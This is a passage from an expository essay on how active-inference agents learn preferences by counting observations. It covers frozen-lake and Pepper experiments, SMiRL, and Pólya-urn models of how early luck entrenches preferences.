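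Salt may also be a special case. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, notes that the pleasantness of many rewards varies with need. Warmth, for example, is more pleasant to someone who is cold. A complete reversal from punishment to reward is rarer. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, which help to signal reward, when the rats had enough sodium. After sodium depletion, salt produced larger peaks of activity than sugar had in earlier work. According to the paper, no other food was known to act as either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's state.

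### How a need spreads

A need usually affects more than one cue. *Needing* (Bosulu, Pezzulo and Hétu, 2024) describes need as a "pervasive surprise", meaning that it influences the whole organism and reflects the organism's distance from its preferred state. A thirsty hiker stays thirsty at every place on the route without water, so all of these places become less preferred at once. Suppose that thirst adds 3 nats of surprise to each of them but none to the bank of a stream. The stream then becomes e³ (about 20) times more preferred, relative to any of them, than it was before.

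In simulations by Bosulu and colleagues, a stronger need made the agent more inclined to occupy its preferred state, independently of predictions of external reward. The need also increased the precision of the stimuli and actions that led to that state. As the hiker grew thirstier, a sign for drinking water would become more compelling, and so would the path it pointed to.

This helps explain how a general need can become a strong wish for one particular thing. But amplification alone could not explain the behaviour of the salt-deprived rats. The lever already had a negative value for them, so amplifying that value would have driven them further away. The need has to change which outcomes lead towards the preferred state before it can make the cues for those outcomes more attractive.

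### Wishes with no obvious deficit

*Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) addresses the origin of an animal's reward function by reviewing theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states and try to reduce the distance between them on several dimensions at once. This is close to Keramati and Gutkin's idea of drive, but some of the goals could be learned.

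One of their examples shows that an animal's choice can depend on how it measures distance. Small birds sometimes take risks when foraging at dusk, because they need enough energy to survive a cold night. Suppose a bird needs 10 more units of food and can choose between a safe patch that offers 6 units and a risky one that offers 0 or 12 with equal probability. The bird will certainly die if it chooses the safe patch, so it should gamble. But if drive is the square of the deficit, the safe patch earns a reward of 84 and the risky one averages 48. Keramati and Gutkin regard aversion to risk as a strength of their theory, and in many situations it would be. To make the bird gamble, the measure of distance would need a sharp penalty at the point where the bird starves.

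A target can also come from outside the body. Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, in *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, had people in a brain scanner collect two kinds of asset. Their payment depended on whichever asset they had less of. Someone with eight of one and three of the other could earn more only by collecting more of the second. The rules therefore gave participants a shortage to correct, although their bodies lacked nothing. They presumably corrected it because they wanted the money, which leaves open why people want money.

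The usual explanation for why people want money is that they have come to associate it with food, shelter and other things that reduce drives. Keramati and Gutkin say that learning can transfer value from a primary reward to whatever predicts it. This explanation is plausible but difficult to test, because money can meet so many present and future needs that a well-fed person still has reasons to want it.

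The theory has trouble even with food when people eat it for pleasure. To explain why someone who is full might eat cake, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant, T, to the reward for very tasty food. If T is 2 and each bite adds one unit of energy, the first bite beyond the set point is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the person eats it. The next is worth −3 + 2 = −1, so they stop. The formula predicts overeating only because T already represents a liking for cake unrelated to need. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system, and they leave social rewards and novelty for later work.

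One response is to add more set points. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026) includes social variables alongside physical ones such as temperature, and treats a shortfall in either as a need. This is reasonable for company, since people who have been alone for a long time often want it more. But a theorist who adds a set point for every wish ends up with the list of desires that Sun and Firestone complained about. A proposed need should at least grow with deprivation and shrink once the animal has had enough. Stamp collecting doesn't fit this pattern well. If a full set has 100 stamps and drive is the square of the number missing, the first stamp reduces drive by 199 and the last by 1, but many collectors want the last one most.

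*Born to act* (Krupnik, 2025) defines desire without starting from a particular bodily deficit. In this account, the brain first makes a general inference about how its feelings are changing, and from there works out how much precision to give particular plans in the present situation. This could cover a desire for stamps as easily as a desire for water. But the first step is so general that something else, presumably learning, must explain why one person's feelings depend on stamps and another's on football.

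Pezzulo and colleagues accept that goals can become independent of the needs behind them. Someone may look for a fancy restaurant without being hungry, although the goal is related to the need to eat or to socialise. They consider this independence useful because it frees people from responding to every immediate demand of the body, but they note that it can go wrong, as in compulsive gambling. A gambler who loses money needed for food has a goal that works against the body's needs. Inherited priors may have constrained how the gambler first learned that goal, but they evidently do not restrain it afterwards.

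## How can an agent learn preferences without reward?

A person who has ordered the same lunch for ten years may want it today mostly because they always have it. An agent could also acquire preferences this way, without a bodily need or a signal that marks any outcome as good. Researchers call this reward-free preference learning. In its simplest form, the agent counts how often it observes each outcome and comes to prefer outcomes in proportion to those counts.

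Sajid and colleagues tried learning the preferences, C, on the three-by-three frozen lake, where they had earlier written them by hand. They suggest learning C when it is hard to specify, for example because the preferences change over time or the modeller knows too little about the task.

### The counting rule

To learn C, an agent has to be unsure of it. It therefore holds a belief about C, which is a probability distribution over all the distributions that C might be. The standard choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number, called a count, for each outcome. With counts c₁ to cₙ, the plausibility of a particular C is proportional to:

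C₁^(c₁ − 1) × C₂^(c₂ − 1) × … × Cₙ^(cₙ − 1)

If every count is 1, every exponent is zero, and the agent finds all possible versions of C equally plausible. When it observes outcome k, Bayes' rule multiplies the expression by the probability of that outcome, which is Cₖ. This raises one exponent by one and leaves the rest unchanged. The new belief is again a Dirichlet distribution, with one more count for outcome k:

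new cₖ = old cₖ + 1

The agent then uses the average of its belief as its preference, which is each count divided by the total:

P(oₖ|C) = cₖ / (c₁ + … + cₙ)

Suppose an agent visits a café that serves it either tea or coffee, and it starts with a count of 1 for each.

| What the café has served | Counts (tea, coffee) | C (tea, coffee) | Tea's advantage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
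| One tea | 2, 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Two teas | 3, 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Three teas | 4, 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Three teas, one coffee | 4, 2 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.69 |

After three teas, the agent behaves as if a modeller had given tea a utility 1.39 nats higher than coffee. (Some implementations average the logarithm of C instead of C itself, which would make the difference 1.83 nats.) The quality of the tea doesn't affect this preference. If the café had served three cups of a bad drink instead, the agent would now prefer that drink by the same amount.

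Statisticians use this rule for ordinary estimates, such as the share of red balls in a bag. Here, unusually, the agent uses the estimate as a goal. Unlike a hand-written C, a C learned by counting changes with the evidence, much as the agent's forecasts do.

### One fall, counted in two places

Active inference agents also use Dirichlet counts to learn about the world, and a bad experience has a quite different effect there. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes how an agent can learn where rewards are. The counts belong to A, which links states to observations, and the agent's preference for reward stays fixed.

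Suppose an agent walks onto the square at the bottom of the lake and falls into the hole. If it adds a count to A, it becomes more confident that this square contains a hole. It will probably go elsewhere next time, since it still has a low preference for holes in C. If it adds the count to C instead, holes become a more expected outcome, which gives it a new reason to go back. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a modeller who lets an agent learn from experience has to decide which beliefs the experience should change.

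An agent can also add a count to the wrong entry. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* points out that an agent that misjudges which state it is in will credit its observations to the wrong state. This mistake could matter when an agent learns preferences over hidden states from past experience, which Mazzaglia and colleagues note is possible. An agent that believed it was in the café when it was in the library next door would come to prefer the café a little more. Preferences over observations don't have this problem, because the agent knows what it observed.

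### How much the starting counts matter

Counts of 4 teas and 1 coffee give the same C as counts of 400 and 100. But one more coffee lowers the first agent's preference for tea from 0.80 to 0.67, and the second agent's only to 0.798. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025), which is about teaching people to control their own brain activity by showing it to them, warns that beliefs learned in this way become entrenched as experience accumulates. One remedy is to let old counts decay. If the agent multiplies its counts by 0.9 before adding each new one, their total settles at 10, and its preferences mostly reflect recent experience.

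Inherited preferences could also enter through the starting counts, which don't have to be whole numbers or record anything the agent has observed. On the frozen lake, starting counts of about 2,981 for the goal, 55 for plain ice and 1 for the hole would reproduce the hand-written C, with its gap of 8 nats between goal and hole. An agent with these counts would have to observe the hole 2,980 more times than the goal before it liked the two equally. Dividing all three counts by 100 would leave the initial C unchanged, but a single observation of the hole would then shrink the gap from 8 nats to 3.4. Natural selection would therefore have to set how firmly an animal holds a preference as well as what the preference is.

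Sajid and colleagues gave their agents no inherited preferences. They set every starting count to 1 for the preferences, C, and to 5 for A, so both distributions began flat but the preferences could change faster. The score on the lake has three possible values. The first observation of one of them raises its probability under C from 0.33 to 0.50, but raises the corresponding entry in A only to 0.375.

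### Three experiments on the lake

In the experiments, Sajid and colleagues switched on the two kinds of learning separately and then together. The earlier agent with a flat C could not acquire preferences.

The first agent could learn only A. It had no preferences and could not form any, so its only task was to find out what was where. Sajid and colleagues simulated this 15 times. In the episode they illustrate, the agent went right twice along the top of the grid and then down to one of the two squares that could hold the goal or the hole, without revisiting any square. Over the next four episodes it took routes that did not overlap with earlier ones, and it kept exploring after the initial survey of the lake. The novelty term of expected free energy led it to choose routes for the information they would bring, whereas an agent that moved at random would often have retraced its steps.

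In the second experiment, the agent could learn C but not A. Sajid and colleagues ran this 10 times for each of two kinds of outcome. In one, the agent came across the hole first. Nothing in its C marked the hole as bad, so each fall only added to the tally, and the agent began to seek the hole out. In the other, the agent kept finding the Frisbee and came to prefer it. Both agents used the same learning rule and started with the same flat preferences, but they ended up with opposite goals because they had met different outcomes.

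To this agent, "positive" and "negative" are simply two of the three values the score can take. Swapping the names would change nothing in the simulation, though they may make the first result look more perverse than it is. The agent also feels no pain when it falls into the hole. An animal that fell into a real hole would feel pain and a racing heart, and if it had inherited preferences about those, its C would not have been flat at the start.

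The third agent could learn both A and C, and Sajid and colleagues ran it 10 times. At first, every square was attractive because the agent was uncertain about what it would observe there. As it explored, this uncertainty shrank and its preferences sharpened. After five trials the agent stopped exploring and went straight to the hole, where it stayed. So the urge to explore delayed a settled preference but did not prevent it.

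Sajid and colleagues first describe the agent in this last experiment as having learned to hide in holes, but soon afterwards describe the same learned preferences as favouring the goal. The rule could produce either result, so this inconsistency does not affect the main point. They present all of these simulations as conceptual illustrations, with example routes and tallies instead of averages over many runs. The results show that counting can produce a hole-seeking agent, but not how often it would.

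### Why the hole collects so many counts

The hole and the goal are both absorbing states, so an agent that enters one cannot leave until the episode ends. In the preference-learning runs, an agent that fell into the hole kept observing the same outcome until it reached the limit of 15 moves.

Suppose an episode has 15 time steps and the agent is in the hole from the fourth step on. It observes plain ice three times and the hole twelve times. If it kept one tally for the whole episode, its counts for goal, ice and hole would go from 1 each to 1, 4 and 13, and the hole's probability under C would already be 72%. The agent entered the hole only once, perhaps by accident, and the other eleven counts come from being stuck there.

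Sajid and colleagues' agent actually learned a separate preference for each time step. One fall would add a single count for the hole at each of the last twelve steps, making the hole twice as probable under C as the goal or plain ice at each of those steps. This is a difference of 0.69 nats per step, or 8.3 nats in total for an agent that compared plans over the whole episode. For that agent, the outcomes of going directly to the hole would be about 4,000 times as probable under C as those of staying on the ice. A square that the agent only crossed would gain a preference at just one step. Lasting outcomes therefore have a large advantage over brief ones, whether or not they are any better for the agent.

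These step-by-step preferences also depend on the layout. The agent learned to prefer safe ice for the first three time steps and a strong outcome after that. Reaching either of the two special squares from the starting corner takes at least three moves, so the early preference for ice reflects the length of the journey. If the trained agent started right next to the hole, its C would still favour waiting on the ice for a few steps before going in. Torresan and colleagues had to specify their step-by-step preferences by hand, whereas this agent learned its preferences from its own experience.

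### What kind of creature am I?

Sajid and colleagues interpret the learned C as a form of self-knowledge. The agent watches what it does, concludes, in their words, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes", and then acts accordingly. On this reading, a prior preference describes how the agent expects itself to behave.

They therefore define success as being able to "learn and then maintain a consistent set of behaviors over time" by minimising free energy. In their view, the ultimate goal is to maintain a coherent phenotype and persist. By that standard, the agent that seeks holes does as well as the one that seeks the Frisbee, because each has learned a consistent set of behaviours and keeps to it.

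In reinforcement learning, the hole-seeker would be a failure, because the task's designer awards points only for the Frisbee and an agent that goes to the hole in every episode scores zero. Sajid and colleagues accept this. They say ulterior motives are "clearly undesirable" in an agent meant to solve a problem someone has set, and that a designer who wants the Frisbee can still write a preference for it into C. But they claim that active inference and reinforcement learning address different problems. Basic reinforcement learning also gives an agent little guidance when there is no reward. When the researchers set all rewards on the lake to zero, an agent using Q-learning, a common method that learns the value of each action in each state, walked in a loop until its moves ran out.

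That looping agent behaved with perfect consistency and never fell into the hole. It fails to meet their definition only because it did not arrive at its behaviour by minimising free energy. Consistency is thus a very weak standard. It can distinguish a settled agent from an erratic one, but it gives no reason to prefer one settled pattern of behaviour to another.

Sajid and colleagues argue that learned preferences might be good for the agent because it learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve, and achievable outcomes support its viability in its environment. This argument partly holds for animals. A living mouse has survived every outcome it has counted so far, so its learned preferences would at least be for survivable things. The lake lacks this safeguard, because the agent returns to the starting corner after every fall and keeps its counts. Even for the mouse, the safeguard is limited.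 If a food were slowly poisoning it, the mouse would still add a count for that food at every meal until it died.

Natural selection would tend to remove a harmful preference that mice inherited. Within a single life, counting can turn what is typical of an agent into what it prefers, but the counting rule does not remove harmful preferences.

The self-knowledge reading also faces a charge of circularity. Sajid and colleagues object that reinforcement learning defines reward in a circle. Someone goes to a café because coffee is rewarding, and we know coffee is rewarding because people go to cafés to get it. They believe that learned preferences avoid this problem. An agent with learned preferences also goes to the hole because it prefers holes, and prefers holes because it goes there, but these two statements concern different times. The agent first fell into the hole before it had any preference,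 and the counts left by that fall helped to cause its later visits. A researcher could read those counts from the agent's memory and predict where it would go next, or change them and watch it go somewhere else. The preference therefore does explain the agent's behaviour, although it began with an accident.

### When the lake changes

In *Active inference, preference learning and adaptive behaviour*, Sajid, Tigas and Friston (2022) compared agents on a lake that stays the same with agents on one that changes. The agents received no reward signal, and their model of the environment was fixed, so they could learn only preferences. Agents on the unchanging lake formed confident beliefs about their own behaviour and acted to satisfy them, while the preferences of those on the changing lake remained uncertain and they kept exploring.

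The counting rule shows why. Suppose there are four outcomes, each with a starting count of 1, and the agent makes 20 observations. If it sees one outcome 17 times and each of the others once, its counts are 18, 2, 2 and 2, and its C gives the frequent outcome a probability of 75%. If it sees each outcome five times, all four counts are 6 and its C is as flat as when it started, so the agent keeps exploring, like the earlier agent with a flat C.

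"Uncertain preferences" can mean two things. An agent with counts of 1, 1, 1 and 1 does not yet know what it prefers, and its next observation will shift its preferences a lot. An agent with four counts of 6 has seen enough to be fairly sure that it has no favourite. Both will explore, but if the lake then stopped changing, the second agent would take longer to settle on a preference. After five more observations of the same outcome, the first agent would give that outcome a probability of 67%, and the second only 38%.

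Sajid, Tigas and Friston consider this flexibility adaptive and compare it to wearing a raincoat in the rain and taking it off indoors. The comparison fits agents that can learn context-dependent preferences, as they say theirs can. It would not fit an agent that kept only a single tally of hours spent in a raincoat, because after a wet month that agent would prefer to wear it indoors too.

They also describe preferred behaviour as leading to states that are necessary for survival, and equate these with the states characteristic of the agent. But a state can be characteristic of an agent without being necessary for its survival. Being in a hole is characteristic of the hole-seeker, for example, but it could have survived just as well with the Frisbee.

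## What do such agents come to prefer in larger and changing worlds?

On the three-by-three lake, the score had only three possible values, so the agent could keep a tally for each. An agent that sees through a camera cannot do this, because it almost never receives the same image twice. It must first be able to group similar situations. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) give an agent this ability with a method called Pepper, which they test on a larger frozen lake and in a simulated three-dimensional world.

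### Learning the categories before the preferences

Pepper has two stages. In the first, the agent moves at random while a neural network, its world model, learns to predict what the agent will observe. The network compresses each image, together with a memory of what came before, into a latent state, a set of variables that each take one of 64 values. One value might come to represent ice with a hole to the left, but nobody labels the values, and many may have no simple description. The network also learns to predict rewards, which it treats like any other observation.

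The researchers then freeze the network, and in the second stage only the preferences change. The agent starts with a flat C and acts for one episode. When the episode ends, it adds its observations to its counts as in the previous section, except that each observation adds a learning rate, α, instead of 1. The updated preferences guide the next episode, and the agent then adds that episode's observations to the counts.

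Pepper can learn preferences over rewards or over latent states. For rewards, the agent adds α at each step to the count for the category of reward it received. For latent states, it keeps a separate count for every value of every variable. The published algorithm updates these counts with the state that the network predicted from earlier events, before using the current image. This makes little difference in a predictable world, where the prediction usually matches the image, but in a world that keeps changing, the agent may count states that it expected but did not find.

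Separate tallies can also create a preference for a combination the agent has never encountered. For example, one variable might represent the agent's position (left or right) and another what it sees (wall or ice). If the agent spends half its time on the left facing a wall and half on the right facing ice, each of the four values gets half of the counts for its variable. Multiplying the shares for "right" and "wall" gives a 25% probability of facing a wall on the right, although that has never happened.

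To choose a plan using its preferences over states, the agent adds up this score for each future step:

G = E[−ln P(o|s)] + E[ln Q(s|π) − ln P(s|C)] − expected information about the world model

E is an average over the agent's predictions. The first two terms are ambiguity and risk, with risk applied to latent states. The last term favours situations the network could learn from, and Sajid and colleagues estimate it by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The version with preferences over rewards instead scores a plan by the average surprise of its predicted rewards under C, and gives credit for information about both hidden states and the world model.

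The agent on the small lake gradually became less curious as it updated A and ran out of things to learn. Pepper's networks, however, no longer change, so their disagreement about a given situation is the same after a hundred visits as after one. If Pepper's agent explores less in later episodes, its growing preferences must be outweighing its curiosity, which has not faded.

A Pepper agent also draws one possible C at random from its belief about C, whereas the agent in the previous section used the average of that belief. With three categories and a count of 1 for each, the probability of any one category averages one third with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the agent may briefly act as if it strongly preferred one category. With a count of 101 for each, the standard deviation is only 0.03, and the agent consistently has no favourite.

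### Five rates of change

In the FrozenLake experiment, 10 agents each learned preferences over 50 episodes of 50 steps. Each map was 16 squares by 16, so an agent could visit at most about a fifth of the squares in one episode. The researchers compared five levels of volatility, from a map that never changed (0%) to one that changed at every step (100%). On the changing maps, the agent also began each episode in a new place.

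To measure exploration, Sajid and colleagues compared an agent's paths in different episodes using the Hausdorff distance. For two paths A and B, it is:

H(A, B) = max { max over a in A of d(a, B), max over b in B of d(b, A) }

Here d(a, B) is the distance from square a to the nearest square on path B. The Hausdorff distance is the largest such distance from any square on either path to the other path. If two paths share their first ten squares, then one stops and the other continues for four squares in a straight line away from it, the Hausdorff distance between them is 4. Identical paths have a distance of zero.

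On the unchanging map, agents settled in a small patch and repeated similar paths. Learning preferences by counting could produce this pattern quickly. Suppose that α and all the starting counts are 1, and that one of a variable's 64 values occurs at every step. After one episode, that value's count is 51 and the others are still 1, which gives it an advantage of ln 51, or 3.9 nats. After 50 episodes its count is 2,501, but its advantage is only 7.8 nats. The first episode therefore supplies half of the final preference, so an agent that happens to start in one corner has a strong reason to stay there before it has seen much of the lake.

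Exploration was greatest at 50% volatility. The counting rule suggests why, since a changing lake keeps an agent's preferences uncertain.

The same explanation fits the most volatile map less well. When the map changed at every step, agents kept returning to one of two favoured places. This may be because the network could no longer predict the tiles, so its predictions, which supply the counts, defaulted to a few common states. Position may also have been one of the few things the agent could still control.

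The Hausdorff distance is an awkward measure of this behaviour. If an agent has two favourite places ten squares apart and stays close to one of them in each episode, the distance between two episodes is near zero when it stays in the same place and about ten when it doesn't. If it visits both places equally often, the average is about five, which might look like moderate exploration. An agent that toured the whole lake by the same route in every episode would score zero.

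Some of the difference between the unchanging map and the others may also come from where the agents started, because two paths that begin far apart can have a large Hausdorff distance even if both end in the same patch. The new starting places cannot explain why exploration peaked at 50% volatility, because agents started in new places at every level above zero.

### A liking for ordinary ice

When agents learned preferences over rewards, they came to favour the neutral tile, which covers most of the map. Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for each category and wanders for a 50-step episode, spending 45 steps on neutral ice, four in holes and one at the goal. The table compares its learned preferences with those a modeller wrote by hand for the small lake.

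| Tile | Count after one episode | Learned C | Hand-written C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2 | 4% | 98.2% |
| Neutral ice | 46 | 87% | 1.8% |
| Hole | 5 | 9% | 0.03% |

The learned preference would keep the agent away from holes most of the time, but it would keep the agent away from the goal even more strongly. It would also give the agent little direction, since neutral ice is almost everywhere. A preference over latent states can be much more specific, because a latent state may distinguish one stretch of ice from another. After the same wandering, one agent could therefore settle in a corner while another keeps roaming, depending on whether each counts observations or latent states.

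### Looking at grey walls

Sajid and colleagues also tested Pepper in TileWorld, a three-dimensional environment in which the agent receives images from its own point of view. They tested only three agents, which came to prefer looking at grey walls.

The method helps explain this result. Walls take up much of the view from many positions, so an agent that has no preferences yet will often count states that go with them. Plain grey is also easy to predict, and the ambiguity term favours predictable images even when C is flat. An agent that keeps trying to move forward against a wall also sees almost the same view at each step, and each step may add to the same counts, much as being stuck in the hole did on the small lake. The experiment does not separate these influences. Painting the walls with a detailed pattern could help to do so, because the walls would be just as common but harder to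 predict.

A blank wall resembles the dark room that critics of active inference ask about. Friston's answer is that a creature leaves the room because it expects something else. That doesn't apply to the TileWorld agents, which started with no such expectations and learned from experience to expect walls. His answer still works for an animal that gets hungry while staring at a wall, but only because the animal inherited preferences about its body, which Pepper leaves out.

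### Forgetting every five episodes

One variant of Pepper resets the preferences every five episodes, and these agents continued to explore. Resetting the accumulated counts does not change the networks or the lake, so this is further evidence that the counts cause an agent to settle.

Forgetting interrupts a preference but doesn't improve it. With the same starting counts and learning rate as before, a value that occurs at every step for five episodes reaches a count of 251 and an advantage of 5.5 nats, most of the 7.8 nats it would have after 50 episodes. The agent then loses this preference and may acquire another one, or the same one again. Over 50 episodes, it could form a preference ten times instead of keeping one throughout.

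A complete reset would also erase useful learning, such as which berries are safe, along with mere habits, such as an attachment to a particular bush. Letting old counts decay, as in the previous section, would lose information more gradually. To preserve inherited preferences, a modeller could also reset the counts to inherited starting values instead of flat ones, so that the agent forgot its habits but kept its original needs.

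### When familiarity leads to skill

A preference for familiar states can produce much more impressive behaviour than staring at walls. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents that were rewarded only for reaching familiar states. At each step, the reward was ln p(s), where p is a distribution fitted to the states the agent had met so far in the episode. The agent therefore received more reward when it kept its surroundings similar to what it had already seen.

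One environment was the video game Tetris, in which falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears them by completing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and did as well as one trained directly to avoid losing. In another game, agents learned to dodge fireballs, and a simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents trained to seek novelty did badly at Tetris because they created increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them.

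SMiRL starts a new record of familiar states in every episode, so it forgets more often than the Pepper variant. Its agents still develop stable skills because a separate network that selects actions keeps learning across episodes. This network can learn that clearing a row now will make the board more predictable later. In the second stage of Pepper, the agent learns only by updating its counts, so resetting them erases everything it has learned since the networks were frozen.

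An agent's preferences depend on its environment at least as much as on its method. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) tested a surprise-minimising agent in two simple worlds. It stood still in an unchanging maze, but in a field of randomly moving butterflies it caught them, because each one it removed made the scene less varied. An agent that maximised surprise reached the goal of the maze but caught no butterflies.

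Hugessen and colleagues then built an agent that could switch between the two aims from one episode to the next. It learned to choose whichever aim made the variety of its experience differ more, in either direction, from that of an agent moving at random. They treated a large difference as a sign that the agent had found something it could control. In the maze, the agent learned to increase surprise and consistently found the goal.

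This suggests why Pepper's agents learned so little of use on a changing lake. In Tetris, the agent can make its world more stable by clearing the board, and in the field it can do so by catching the butterflies. But the lake's map changes however the agent behaves, so the agent can only find a place or a category of tile that remains familiar. A fairer test of whether learned preferences produce adaptive behaviour would let the agent reduce the volatility, for example by building a bridge that stayed in place when the ice moved.

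### Survival and the designer's goals

Sajid and colleagues gave their agents no bodily needs and measured how varied and how predictable the agents' behaviour became, not whether they survived. Berseth and colleagues, by contrast, counted lost games, falls and hits from fireballs. Grimbly and colleagues tracked the true state of their agent's body and found that either of their two methods cut the time it spent with two needs close to fatal levels from about 2% of steps to less than 0.1%. A similar measurement for Pepper would show whether agents that had settled in a familiar patch stayed healthier than agents that kept moving.

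Results from ten agents on the lake and three in TileWorld show that Pepper can produce these preferences, but they give little idea of how common each would be in other worlds. The Pepper paper presents both experiments as a check that the method behaves plausibly. Follow-up work has been slow to make the basic comparisons. In late 2025, Torresan and colleagues compared hand-written preferences on a small grid, but still left the learning of preferences with Dirichlet counts in different environments to future research.

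Sajid and colleagues warn that a designer who lets an agent learn its own preferences can no longer set its goals in the usual way. They note that preferences learned without reward can conflict with objective goals, and give kleptomania as an example. Similarly, a robot meant to clean a warehouse would be no use to a company if it had learned to prefer looking at the walls.

Experiments with SMiRL suggest a partial remedy. Berseth and colleagues gave their agent a record of states before it began, and it treated them as states it had already experienced. When they supplied a checkerboard pattern in Tetris, the agent arranged blocks to imitate it. In a walking task, they combined SMiRL with an ordinary reward for walking and supplied eight recordings of walking, each 256 steps long. The robot learned faster and fell less often than without the recordings.

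A designer could do something similar with Pepper by setting the starting counts, but the latent states make this harder than it was on the small lake. None of the 64 values is labelled "clean floor". The designer would have to show the network many images of clean floors, see which values it assigned to them and add counts for those values. If the network used the same values for grey walls, the extra counts would make the robot prefer those too.

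## Do learned preferences drift toward whatever is frequent?

Agents that learned their preferences by counting observations came to prefer holes, plain ice and grey walls, which they had observed often. Sajid and colleagues say that such preferences reflect the "relative frequencies of outcomes encountered", so frequency influences them by design. The worry is that frequency is the only influence, and that an agent will come to want whatever its surroundings supply. The extent to which this happens depends on how much the agent's actions affect what it observes.

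### When the agent has no influence

Suppose an agent lives where 70% of days are grey and 30% are sunny. It starts with a count of 1 for each and every morning adds 1 to the count for that day's weather. After 1,000 days the counts will be about 701 for grey and 301 for sunny, so its C gives grey days a probability of about 70%. Almost every agent in this climate ends up with the same preference, whatever the weather was like in its first few weeks. The preference can't change the weather, but it could affect a later decision about where to live, because risk would be lowest in a town where 70% of days were grey.

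Inherited starting counts would only slow this drift down. If the agent started with 99 counts for sunny days and 1 for grey, the gap of 98 would shrink by 0.4 a day on average. After about 245 days the agent would like both equally, and from then on it would prefer grey.

The agents on the large frozen lake were in a similar position, because they could move around but could hardly avoid plain ice. Sajid and colleagues found no clear difference between the reward preferences learned on fixed and changing maps. Rearranging the tiles moves the ice but doesn't make it less common. Sajid and colleagues recommend giving agents a richer set of categories to learn over.

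### When the agent's choices feed its counts

In the earlier café example, the agent drank whatever it got. Suppose it can now order tea or coffee. To keep the example simple, each order always brings the right drink, and the agent ignores any information it might gain.

If action i is certain to produce outcome i, the formula for risk has only one term, 1 × ln(1/Cᵢ), which equals −ln Cᵢ. Ambiguity is zero. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(−g × risk), where the precision g determines how strongly it favours the better plan. Substituting −ln Cᵢ for the risk gives:

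P(action i) = Cᵢ^g / Σ Cⱼ^g = cᵢ^g / Σ cⱼ^g

The second step works because each Cᵢ is a count, cᵢ, divided by the same total. When g is 1, the agent orders each drink in proportion to its count.

Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. An urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. In the café, red balls represent counts for tea and black balls represent counts for coffee.

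The agent's first order is tea with probability 1/2. If it is, the counts become 2 for tea and 1 for coffee, so the second order is also tea with probability 2/3. The probability of two teas is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two coffees also have a probability of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. Every possible number of teas is thus equally likely, and *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) states that this holds for any number of draws. After 100 orders, an agent is as likely to have ordered 100 teas as 50. In contrast, 100 tosses of a fair coin give exactly 50 heads about 8% of the time and practically never give 100.

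Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, reports that the share of tea settles down in the long run. If both counts start at 1, it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. Early luck strongly affects where it settles. An agent whose first order is tea has a 75% chance of ordering tea more often than coffee in the long run, and after three teas in a row the chance is 94%. Later orders matter much less. If the agent has ordered 70 teas and 30 coffees, its long-run share of tea will probably be within nine percentage points of 70%.

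Other values of g lead to different results. The table shows the probability that the next order is tea.

| Counts (tea, coffee) | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 2 | Always the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2, 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| 3, 1 | 63% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 4, 1 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |

*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes what happens in the long run. When g is below 1, the shares even out at 50% each, regardless of how the agent started. When g is above 1, the agent eventually settles on one drink and never orders the other again. With g = 2, there is a 54% chance that it sticks to its first drink for ever, whereas an agent that always orders its favourite is certain to do so.

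Pepper comes close to this last case because it always follows the plan that scores best under its randomly drawn C. In the café, it would have a 75% chance of ordering tea after one tea and a 94% chance after three. After 70 teas and 30 coffees, it would hardly ever order coffee again.

Lasting outcomes act like a higher g. If one choice commits an agent to the same outcome for twelve steps, as falling into the hole can, any difference in risk counts twelve times, so an agent with a precision of 1 would choose as if its precision were 12. This helps explain why Sajid and colleagues' agents settled firmly after only a few episodes.

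### Partial control

Most real actions fall somewhere between choosing the drink and watching the weather. Suppose the café's machine runs out of coffee one time in ten and serves tea instead, but runs out of tea only one time in a hundred. The agent counts what it drinks and continues to order as if the machine always worked, with g = 1. Its share of tea, x, is stable when the following holds:

x = 0.99x + 0.10(1 − x)

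The solution is x = 0.91. The agent will eventually drink tea 91% of the time, however the first few orders turn out, because tea is easier to get. Pemantle describes the symmetrical version, Friedman's urn, in which each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the two colours end up with equal shares.

So with g = 1, even a small amount of outside influence eventually overrides early luck, but this can take a very long time. On average, the café agent gets halfway from its current share to 91% only when its total number of drinks has grown more than 500-fold. An agent that has had 100 drinks would need over 50,000 more, so in practice the effect of early luck could last for its whole life.

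### Discovering a taste or creating one

Sajid and colleagues interpret preference learning as an agent finding out what kind of creature it is. Pólya's urn gives a reason to doubt this. Pemantle explains that draws from the urn have the same statistics as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. A second kind of agent could be born with a fixed taste for tea, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. It would order tea at that rate and keep a tally to learn what that taste is. The order histories of many such agents would look exactly like those of many agents that order in proportion to their counts.

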